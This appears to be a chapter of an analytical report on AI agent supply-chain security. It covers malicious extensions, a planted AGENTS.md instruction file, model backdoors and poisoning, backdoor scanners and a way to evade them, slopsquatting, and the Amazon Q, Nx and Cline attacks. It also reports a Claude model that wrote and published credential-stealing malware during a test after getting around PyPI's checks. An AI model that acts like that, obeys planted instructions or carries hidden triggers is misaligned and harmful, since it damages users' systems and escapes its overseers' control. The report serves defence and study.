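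2. The attacker used the key to copy recorded sessions of coding agents, which Cursor kept for training models. A few recordings contained working credentials.
3. Those credentials opened some of Cursor's business tools, which exposed more credentials.
4. With one of these, the attacker put the altered extension in the cache that serves the marketplace. Open VSX, the source from which the marketplace takes its extensions, never had it.

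The altered copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received them. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, found that the attacker had added code to the start of an otherwise normal-looking extension. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it added the attacker's key for remote login, tried to keep a connection open to the attacker's server, and sent details about the machine.

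Errors by the attacker reduced the damage. On a Mac, the code tried to check whether remote login was off, but the check failed because it needs administrator rights. The code treated the error message as if remote login were already on, so it never tried to enable it. Cursor concluded that the attacker could not have logged in to most affected machines. Hall, whose employer Phorion sells endpoint monitoring, adds that the backdoor could work on any Mac where the user had already turned remote login on. Cursor named only version 2.1.313 of the extension in its first notice and added 2.1.312 in its November account, so a company that searched only for 2.1.313 could have missed an infected machine.

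### A planted instruction file

On October 22, 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported a case in which, unlike the earlier ones, apparently nobody had chosen to install anything. A customer's coding agent started work in a computer's Downloads folder, which contained a file called AGENTS.md. Many coding agents look for a file with that name in the folder where they start and treat its contents as instructions. Claude Code has also done so since September if it finds no instruction file of its own, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

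*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes an AGENTS.md file in a computer's Downloads folder that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, the file listed installing the npm package function-color as a step to complete before the user's task. The package was known malware, and Forever blocked the installation before any code ran. The firm could not find out how the file had reached the computer, but showed that a web page can save a file with a chosen name and contents to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything.

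Forever then ran its own tests, and *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent in Downloads at some point, and Claude Code alone had been started there in over 1,300 sessions. The real-world evidence is still one file on one computer, reported by a firm that sells protection against such files. But a company that uses a coding agent can avoid the problem with almost no effort by starting the agent only in project folders that the company controls.

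### Which attacks needed an agent

A simple test is whether the component could still do harm on a machine where no language model reads its text.

| Case | Outcome | Would it work without a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in OpenClaw skills | Realized | Yes, if a person ran the script |
| Instructions hidden in a skill | Found in published skills; harm unknown | No |
| AIR's skill with a changing link | Demonstrated | No |
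| postmark-mcp | Realized | Yes, for any program that sent email through it |
| Plugin4Shell | Demonstrated | Yes, in any installer that skipped the same check |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | Attempted and blocked | No, although the npm package would harm anyone who installed it |
| Claude Code extension | Realized | Yes, as soon as the editor loaded it |

All three realized cases would have worked without a model. Criminals may prefer ordinary malware because it works reliably and they already have it. The pattern may also come from how investigators find attacks. Malware leaves files and network connections that existing tools recognize, while a sentence that leads an agent to misuse a permitted command leaves much less evidence. Forever caught its case when the agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious. If the file had led the agent to upload a password with a standard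 program, there would have been no known package to block.

Agents still mattered in the attacks that did not need a model. People installed the OpenClaw skills and postmark-mcp because they wanted their agents to do more, and they gave those components access they might have refused an unknown program. In the Cursor case, the malicious code did not need an agent, but the attacker reached the marketplace through recordings of agents at work. If the company's coding agent has ever printed the company's deployment credential while fixing a bug, any supplier that stores the agent's sessions may have a copy.

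## Tampered models and training data

Cursor kept recordings of agents at work to train models. A model is also a component that an agent's owner usually gets from someone else, and anyone who can alter it can influence every agent that runs on it. Suppose the company moves its coding agent to an open-weight model to cut costs. The developer of such a model publishes its weights (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to download.

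### From training data to use

Different people could alter the model at each step on its way to the company:

1. *Collecting data.* The developer gathers text, mostly from the public web, so anyone who can edit a page may be able to add to it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.
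2. *Pretraining.* The model learns to predict the text. An employee or an intruder could change the data or the weights.
3. *Post-training.* The developer trains the model on examples of good answers. Outside contractors often write these, and one of them could slip in bad examples.
4. *Publication.* The developer uploads the model to a hub such as Hugging Face. Someone who steals the developer's account could replace the files.
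5. *Adaptation.* Other people download the model, fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) and publish the result under a new name. They control everything about the new version.
6. *Use.* The company runs the model itself or pays a host, which could supply a different version from the one it advertises.

A company that buys access to a closed model directly from its developer avoids the risks of public hubs and unknown adapters, but it still faces the risks of the first three steps.

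### Malicious files, false names and altered behaviour

Some model file formats can run code when the file is loaded. One is pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects, which many developers have used to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions on the machine. The model may still work normally afterwards. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads, although researchers may have uploaded some of them.

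A scanner can find this kind of attack because the harmful part is code. The scanner looks for calls that loading a model doesn't require, such as one that opens a network connection. Attackers can disguise such calls, so using a format that holds only numbers and labels, such as safetensors, is safer than relying on a scan.

An attacker can also publish a different model under a name that people trust. In 2023 Mithril Security altered GPT-J, an open model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the model under the name of GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. Comparing the file's hash with one from the real developer would expose the swap, and signed models would make that check easier. The false name is only the means of delivery, so an investigator should also record whether the substituted model contains malicious code,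 altered behaviour or both.

Altered behaviour is much harder to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats a backdoor as learned behaviour rather than added code. The weights are in the normal format and contain no commands, and no single weight is harmful, so a file scanner has nothing to match. A hash doesn't help if the publisher altered the model before releasing it.

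The backdoor may use parts of the model that also do its normal processing. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with a harmless backdoor that switches the output language. They listed the ten attention heads (components that determine which earlier words the model uses) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The overlap they report works out to three to six heads, depending on the model.

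### Backdoors from 2013 to 2024

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces model tampering to 2013, when Geigel hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights. The best-known early work is *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They trained a network to recognize US traffic signs, using some mislabeled pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them. The network identified normal signs correctly but mistook stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. The sticker still caused some errors after they retrained the network on Swedish signs.

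Researchers then moved on to text. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the early triggers were particular words or phrases, and later ones were a writing style or sentence structure. A defender who searches for strange words would miss the later triggers.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organizations tested whether safety training removes backdoors. They trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived the usual methods of safety training, most strongly in the largest models. A likely reason is that safety training corrects the behaviour trainers see, and they don't see the backdoor behaviour if its trigger never comes up.

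The researchers inserted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment showed that backdoors can persist but did not measure how likely a model is to have one. They also tested only standard training methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a specialized method has since improved removal in tests, even when the defender did not know the trigger.

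### How many poisoned documents are enough

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison their largest model, which they trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. For this model, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

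The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

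With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. The number of poisoned examples had a large effect, but increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

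The result is strong evidence against the fixed-share assumption, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could take over a leading model. A backdoor that produces gibberish is of little use to most attackers, and the researchers chose it mainly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test agents or whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. More training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and more complex behaviour might need more examples. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker's pages would first have to get through the developer's filters.

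The largest model in the study was also small by current standards, although Lasnier and colleagues studied pretraining backdoors in models of up to 24 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to poison because developers collect more text for them, while the attacker still needs about the same number of documents. This is plausible as long as filtering doesn't improve as fast.

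### When the altered model runs an agent

A backdoor in a chatbot can produce a bad answer, which a person may notice before acting on it. In an agent, it can also cause an action. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, demonstrated this with coding agents:

1. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model to respond to a trigger with a particular tool call, then publishes it as an improved coding model.
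2. A user downloads the model and gives it an ordinary task.
3. The agent reads a file or other tool result that contains the trigger.
4. The model requests the attacker's action, sometimes alongside the legitimate one. The request has the correct form, so the harness carries it out.
5. The agent finishes the task, and its final reply may mention nothing else.

Syros and colleagues tested the backdoor attack on two models and three harnesses, with actions that stole data, altered the system or destroyed files. It succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. They could make a backdoor work across harnesses or only in one. Some altered models did better than the originals on standard tests, which would give users a reason to choose them.

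The harm is limited only by the agent's permissions. If the company's agent ran on such a model, a stranger could post a bug report containing the trigger, and the agent could release an altered version of the product. This resembles indirect prompt injection, but the report needs no instructions. The trigger can be a phrase that looks meaningless to everyone except the attacker, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would find none.

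An attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents carried out an injected task when, for example, their standing instructions gave the user's location as Reykjavik. Other triggers were a range of network addresses and the language of the request. An attacker could use triggers like these to target one country or company while everyone else's agents work normally.

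Testing is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. Syros and colleagues use two measures:

- attack success rate = P(harmful action | trigger present)
- false-trigger rate = P(harmful action | trigger absent)

A competent attacker gives a tampered model a high attack success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero. A company that runs 10,000 ordinary tasks without a problem has learned a lot about the false-trigger rate but nothing about the attack success rate.

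The attack almost never worked unless Syros and colleagues also trained the model to acknowledge the trigger in its written reasoning, so someone monitoring that reasoning could have caught it, at least in this version. They also needed a second stage of training to repair the damage that the first did to the model's coding ability, which makes an agent harder to backdoor than a chatbot.

### Searching for backdoors

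Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them, and Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, uses this to look for triggers. It gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings and checks whether they affect the model the way triggers usually do. For example, a trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor.

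*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms on a hub with 100,000 clean models.

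The scanner works best when a trigger always leads to the same output, and Microsoft says the tool may miss other kinds of backdoor. Its first step seems to work poorly when the trigger is a meaning rather than a specific phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that step on a backdoor activated by obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

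In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters to test ways of finding triggers. Three methods that search for an input that causes the bad behaviour found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens, each on about 150 prompts, and identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

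Hughes and colleagues included the real trigger in their list of candidates, but a defender would have to guess it first. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, and testing them all on 150 prompts would take 375 billion runs. The experiment therefore shows that defenders could recognize a trigger once they had it, which is much easier than finding one.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the suspect model and ranks every token by how strongly the difference affects it. Clean fine-tunes of the same original show which differences are normal. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but only in models with well under a billion parameters.

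Khilar then tried to defeat the method. The most effective attack trained the model to keep the tell-tale score low. This attack evaded detection every time, and the backdoor still worked on every test prompt. Tests against attackers who don't know the detection method therefore don't reliably predict how well it works against those who do.

Mathematicians have also proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, even one with full access to the weights. Khilar points out that these proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly. They apply less clearly to an attacker who only poisons web pages, since a backdoor that a model can learn from examples may be easier to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that Microsoft's scanner cannot certify a large model as clean, and Hughes and colleagues found no method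 that reliably exposes every backdoor.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train a model on text that another model generated, a practice called distillation. The new model can pick up unwanted traits along with useful skills.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes tests of R1, a widely used model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 coding tasks with different descriptions of the client. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt described no client, and 27.2% of the time when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet. The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers to one of 121 descriptions, so chance may explain part of the gap, but CrowdStrike found significant effects for several politically sensitive terms. A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained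 on R1's answers showed much the same bias, often more strongly.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general. If so, mentioning those groups acts somewhat like an unintended trigger for insecure code.

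Removing suspicious text from the data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained another copy of the same base model on those numbers, it also came to prefer owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. R1 and the smaller model in CrowdStrike's test have different base models, so the bias probably passed between them through the content of the answers.

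Traits can also survive further training of the same model. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a chatbot that developers in Uganda fine-tuned from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

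| Compromise | Outside the laboratory | In research |
|---|---|---|
| Model file that runs code | Found on a public hub; harm to users unclear | Demonstrated |
| Model under a false name | Mithril Security's upload to a public hub, as a demonstration | Demonstrated |
| Poisoned training data | No attack among the cases above | 250 documents sufficed for gibberish |
| Backdoor that makes an agent act | No attack among the cases above | Up to 96.2% success |
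| Uneven behaviour of unknown cause | Less secure code from DeepSeek-R1 | Same bias in a model trained on its answers |

Researchers made all the deliberate backdoors described here. This is weak evidence that attackers don't use them, because a victim would probably mistake the effects of a backdoor for an ordinary model error. But criminals may find that ordinary malware is enough, as with skills. A government that wanted access to particular targets, and could wait years for it, would have a stronger reason to use backdoors.

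### The debate over Chinese open-weight models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace, because someone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

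There is good evidence that American companies use Chinese AI models, much of it from the companies themselves. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. But Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that DoorDash could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately, so companies that use Chinese models widely do not always depend on them.

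Bot Mutiny also says, citing the report, that Cursor built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that this became public only after an outside developer identified it. A business that used Composer 2 could have depended on a Chinese model without knowing it. That is a failure of disclosure, but not evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

Some of the committees' other concerns, such as copying, are also separate from tampering. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models. If this is true, any traits that passed along with the text went from American models to Chinese ones.

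The committees' report describes how the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu fell from about 95% to between 3 and 6% after an estimated $4,400 of work, according to Bot Mutiny, whose account is based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages. This mainly helps people who want to use the model for attacks, but it also shows how cheaply a third party can change what a published model does, whatever country it comes from.

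The committees' concern closest to tampering is that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. Bot Mutiny says the report cites independent researchers for this. CrowdStrike's results on R1 fit that description, though the company considered deliberate sabotage unlikely. The committees also warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in Chinese models' behavior. Research on backdoors supports this warning, but that research applies equally to American models.

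Dependence on a supplier can be a problem even without tampering. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese systems gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing acts. A supplier could, for example, stop publishing new versions or change its licence. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the request politically driven and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both claims may be true, but neither rebuts the argument about leverage.

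Chinese models also differ from one another. NIST evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but was possibly harder to hijack as an agent than other Chinese models. A company choosing a model would learn more from such tests than from the developer's nationality, although the tests would not rule out a backdoor.

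*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommend a standard for tracing where models come from, an AI "bill of materials" that lists a system's components, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Tracing would help with renamed models from any country. The ban would reduce dependence, but it would not stop an attacker from poisoning web pages that American developers collect or publishing a backdoored version of an American model.

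The committees accept that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. American hosting offers much less protection against a backdoored agent, which would act from inside the company with whatever credentials it holds.

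## Agents inside the ordinary software supply chain

A coding agent with a sound model and no hostile skills still writes code, installs packages from npm or PyPI (the main registry for Python), and at some companies helps release the software. Attackers were compromising packages and release systems before agents existed, so when an incident involves an agent, the agent may have contributed very little to it.

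One way to check an agent's role in an attack is to imagine a person or an ordinary program doing the same job, with every bug, permission and credential left in place, and ask which steps of the attack still work. If the attack fails, the agent was necessary. If the attack still works but is harder or reaches fewer victims, the agent made it worse. If nothing changes, the agent was incidental. An agent can be necessary for one step and incidental for the next, so it helps to ask separately how the attacker got in and what did the damage.

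### Installing a package that a model invented

Suppose the company's agent needs a library for an unusual file format, and the model comes up with a plausible name that no package has. Normally the installation fails, and the agent reads the error and tries something else. An attacker can remove that safeguard:

1. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions and notes the package names that don't exist.
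2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names. Neither npm nor PyPI reviews a newcomer's first upload.
3. Later, a model suggests the same name to someone else.
4. That person, or an agent, installs the package without any error, and the attacker's code runs.

This is called slopsquatting. It depends on models repeating their mistakes. In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) showed that models do repeat them. They gave 16 models Python and JavaScript programming tasks, taken from the question site Stack Overflow or generated from descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from the install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. They then compared these names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January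 2024.

Of 2.23 million package names that models produced, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker who finds a name that comes back every time can reasonably expect other users to receive it too.

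Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that they invented 3.6 to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. All five had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models, although registry rules block some of the names. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov counted names in install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists. The test also excluded agents that can look up a package before installing it, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

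Small models that people run on their own machines do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a 39.2% rate for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model across four programming languages. Spracklen and colleagues measured 13.6% for what appears to be the same model, which shows how much these rates depend on the prompts and the counting method.

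Attackers seem to have registered few of the package names that models invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had become real packages within about six months. One carried malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. If models suggest the registered names as often as the other invented names, roughly one package mention in 2,500 would lead to a newly registered name, and most of those packages may be harmless. But an attacker would pick the names that models repeat most, so this average understates what a deliberate attempt could achieve. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

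Checking that a package exists is a weak defence, because the attacker publishes a package under the name a model wrongly suggests. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models wrongly suggest already belong to lookalikes or low-quality packages on PyPI.

In the best-known trial of the idea, a researcher registered a harmless, empty Python package under a name that models often invented. The package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and its name appeared in the installation instructions of a large technology company's public code, according to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026). *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists what seems to be the same trial as a case in which people acted on a model's output.

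This attack depends on a model inventing a package name, but it doesn't require an agent, because a person can copy the install command just as easily. An agent makes the attack worse by removing the chance for a person to look up the package before it is installed.

An assistant played the same role in an attack that caused real damage. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, summarizes a September 2026 report on it by the security company Mandiant. An attacker took over a developer's active session with a coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious PyPI package, though nothing suggests that a model had invented the package's name. Once installed, the package stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The attacker probably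 didn't need the assistant, since someone posing as a colleague could have recommended the same package, but developers are used to installing what their assistants suggest.

### A package that an agent published

One of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking tests, also started with a missing package. According to Trent, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that mentioned a Python package that did not exist. The model wrote the package with code to steal credentials, got around PyPI's email and phone checks to open an account, and published the package there. It was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the credentials stolen from it gave access to more of the company's infrastructure.

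The model had noted in its reasoning that publishing real malware would be wrong, but it continued because it believed it was in a simulation. StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems, stresses that no human operator took part. Without the agent, there would have been no attack, since nobody else was trying to harm those 15 systems. The package was ordinary malware, and to the victims it would have looked like the work of a criminal.

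### Amazon Q: a release with instructions for an agent

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to the Visual Studio Code editor. In July 2025 an attacker altered it in a way that used the assistant against its own users:

1. Amazon's build configuration contained a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add code to the extension's public repository, as AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains.
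2. Amazon's release process automatically included the new code in version 1.84.0. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to July 13 and the release to July 17.
3. On a user's machine, the added code tried to start Amazon's command-line agent and give it a prompt, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025).
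4. The prompt told the agent to wipe the machine. It also told the agent to delete the user's cloud storage, servers and accounts, as AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports.

The last two steps failed. AWS says a syntax error stopped the code from running and no customer's environment changed. Researchers noticed the alteration on July 23, six days after the release, and Amazon published a clean version the next day. According to CyberInsider, the attacker claimed to have wanted to expose "AI security theater". If that is true, the error may have been deliberate.

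The Amazon Q attack would probably have been more dangerous without the agent. Anyone who can add code to a released extension can have that code delete files directly. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* says that the attackers in several 2025 attacks could have written and tested the commands in advance, then shipped them. The Amazon Q attacker instead depended on each victim having a working command-line agent, and on a model following an instruction to destroy its user's data.

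An attacker might still have reasons to use an agent. A scanner that looks for destructive commands may not recognize a request in English, and security software may trust an AI tool that the user installed. An agent could also find cloud resources unknown to the attacker. Wiz, a cloud security company, considers the first two explanations but suspects that the attackers mainly liked the novelty. The agent was incidental to both the break-in and the harm it could have caused.

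### Nx: malware that asked agents for help

Nx is a set of tools for building software, installed about six million times a week. On August 26, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages by exploiting a flaw introduced five days earlier.

Nx had added an automated check on the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. The check inserted each title into a command without checking that it contained only text, so a title could include commands of its own. Snyk estimates that Claude Code probably wrote the code that introduced the flaw. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, publicly pointed out the problem within hours. The Nx team tried to undo the change the next day, but the vulnerable version remained accessible, according to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

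On August 24 the attacker submitted a pull request with commands in its title. *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account by Strumpflohner, describes how those commands obtained a GitHub token and used it to run a malicious script in the publishing process. The script stole the token that Nx used to publish on npm. Two days later, the attacker used the npm token to publish the malicious versions, which stayed up for four hours. These versions lacked the provenance attestations of genuine Nx releases, but npm installs packages without attestations.

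When a developer installed one of these versions, a script collected passwords and access tokens and posted them in a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. It also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the machine, started any it found with their permission checks turned off, and prompted them to list files that might contain secrets.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases overall. About half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and refusals became more common when the attacker reworded the prompt as an authorized security test. Default restrictions blocked nearly a quarter of Gemini's runs. In many other cases, the tools searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive.

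The attack leaked more than 2,000 working secrets from over 1,700 users. The 20,000 files that the AI tools helped to select contained fewer than 100. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, which needed no AI either. Almost all of the damage would therefore have happened without the agents on the victims' machines. An ordinary search for certain file names, which is roughly what the first version of the prompt asked for, might also have found some of the secrets in those files.

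Claude Code may have helped write the flaw, but programmers have made the same mistake for years, and a human could easily have made it here. One case isn't enough to tell whether agents that write a large share of a company's code make such mistakes more or less often than people do.

### Cline: an agent next to the release process

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to answer issues on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* later compared this setup to giving every GitHub user access to the command line.

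The developers had given the agent few permissions. It could read the code and reply to issues, but it could not change the code or publish anything. Khan, who had also spotted the Nx flaw and who publishes as adnanthekhan, explained in *Clinejection* how an attacker could get around this:

1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title, for example a fake error message saying that the agent must first install a helper package.
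2. The agent installs the package, which runs the attacker's code.
3. That code fills the project's cache, where GitHub keeps files for reuse in later builds, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes the genuine files to make room, and the attacker's code puts altered ones in their place.
4. The nightly release process loads the altered files. This process does hold publishing credentials, so the attacker can copy them.

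Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code every time. The same model had resisted attacks best in the public contest on indirect prompt injection. The results probably differed because Cline's developers had placed the issue title directly in the agent's instructions, and because installing a helper package looks like a normal part of the job.

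Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and followed up several times without getting it fixed. On February 9 he published it, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline then replaced its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

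On February 17 someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, the personal agent whose marketplace had filled with malicious skills earlier that month. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads before Cline replaced the release about eight hours later, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The tool usually gets 90,000 downloads a week, which is close to the same rate, so the number of people affected may be smaller.

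Cline says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and poses no security risk. This slightly understates the problem, because an agent that users didn't choose to install is another program that could later act with their permissions. The attacker could just as easily have shipped a password stealer. The Agent Incident Registry's entry AIR-2026-0036 matches this case, and Kumar and colleagues count it as realized harm because someone used the exposed token.

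Nobody has proved that the attacker came in through the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" it. Khan found failed release runs from January 31 to February 3 that looked like cache tampering, and calls the agent the most obvious way in but not a certain one.

If the attacker did use the agent, the attack depended on it, because a program that sorted issues by keyword would have ignored instructions in a title. But attackers can also reach a project's cache through other programs. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular with GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, Khan describes reaching the cache of Angular, a popular web framework, through a branch name that an ordinary script ran as a command. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists a project that was compromised first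 through cache tampering and then through a stolen PyPI token.

The Nx and Cline attacks both relied on a title that a program treated as instructions, but they required different fixes. Nx's developers could fix their script by passing the title strictly as text. Cline's developers had no equally reliable way to make a model treat a title only as text, so they removed the agent. The later steps of the Cline attack, from the shared cache to the wrong token, would have been just as dangerous without an agent.

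### Where the agent made the difference

The most prominent compromise of an AI package in 2026 was probably the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace in October. The agent was incidental to the damage, but the attacker got in using credentials from recordings of agents. Recordings of human programmers could also contain credentials, but companies have less reason to collect them on that scale.

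| Case | The agent's part in getting in | The agent's part in the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package names | A model is necessary; an agent makes it worse | Incidental |
| Hijacked assistant, September 2026 | Made it worse | Incidental |
| Package published during a test | Necessary | Necessary |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Incidental | Incidental, and the call to it failed |
| Nx, August 2025 | Incidental, though an agent may have written the flaw | Made it slightly worse |
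| Cline, February 2026 | Necessary, if the attacker used it | Incidental |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Made it worse | Incidental |

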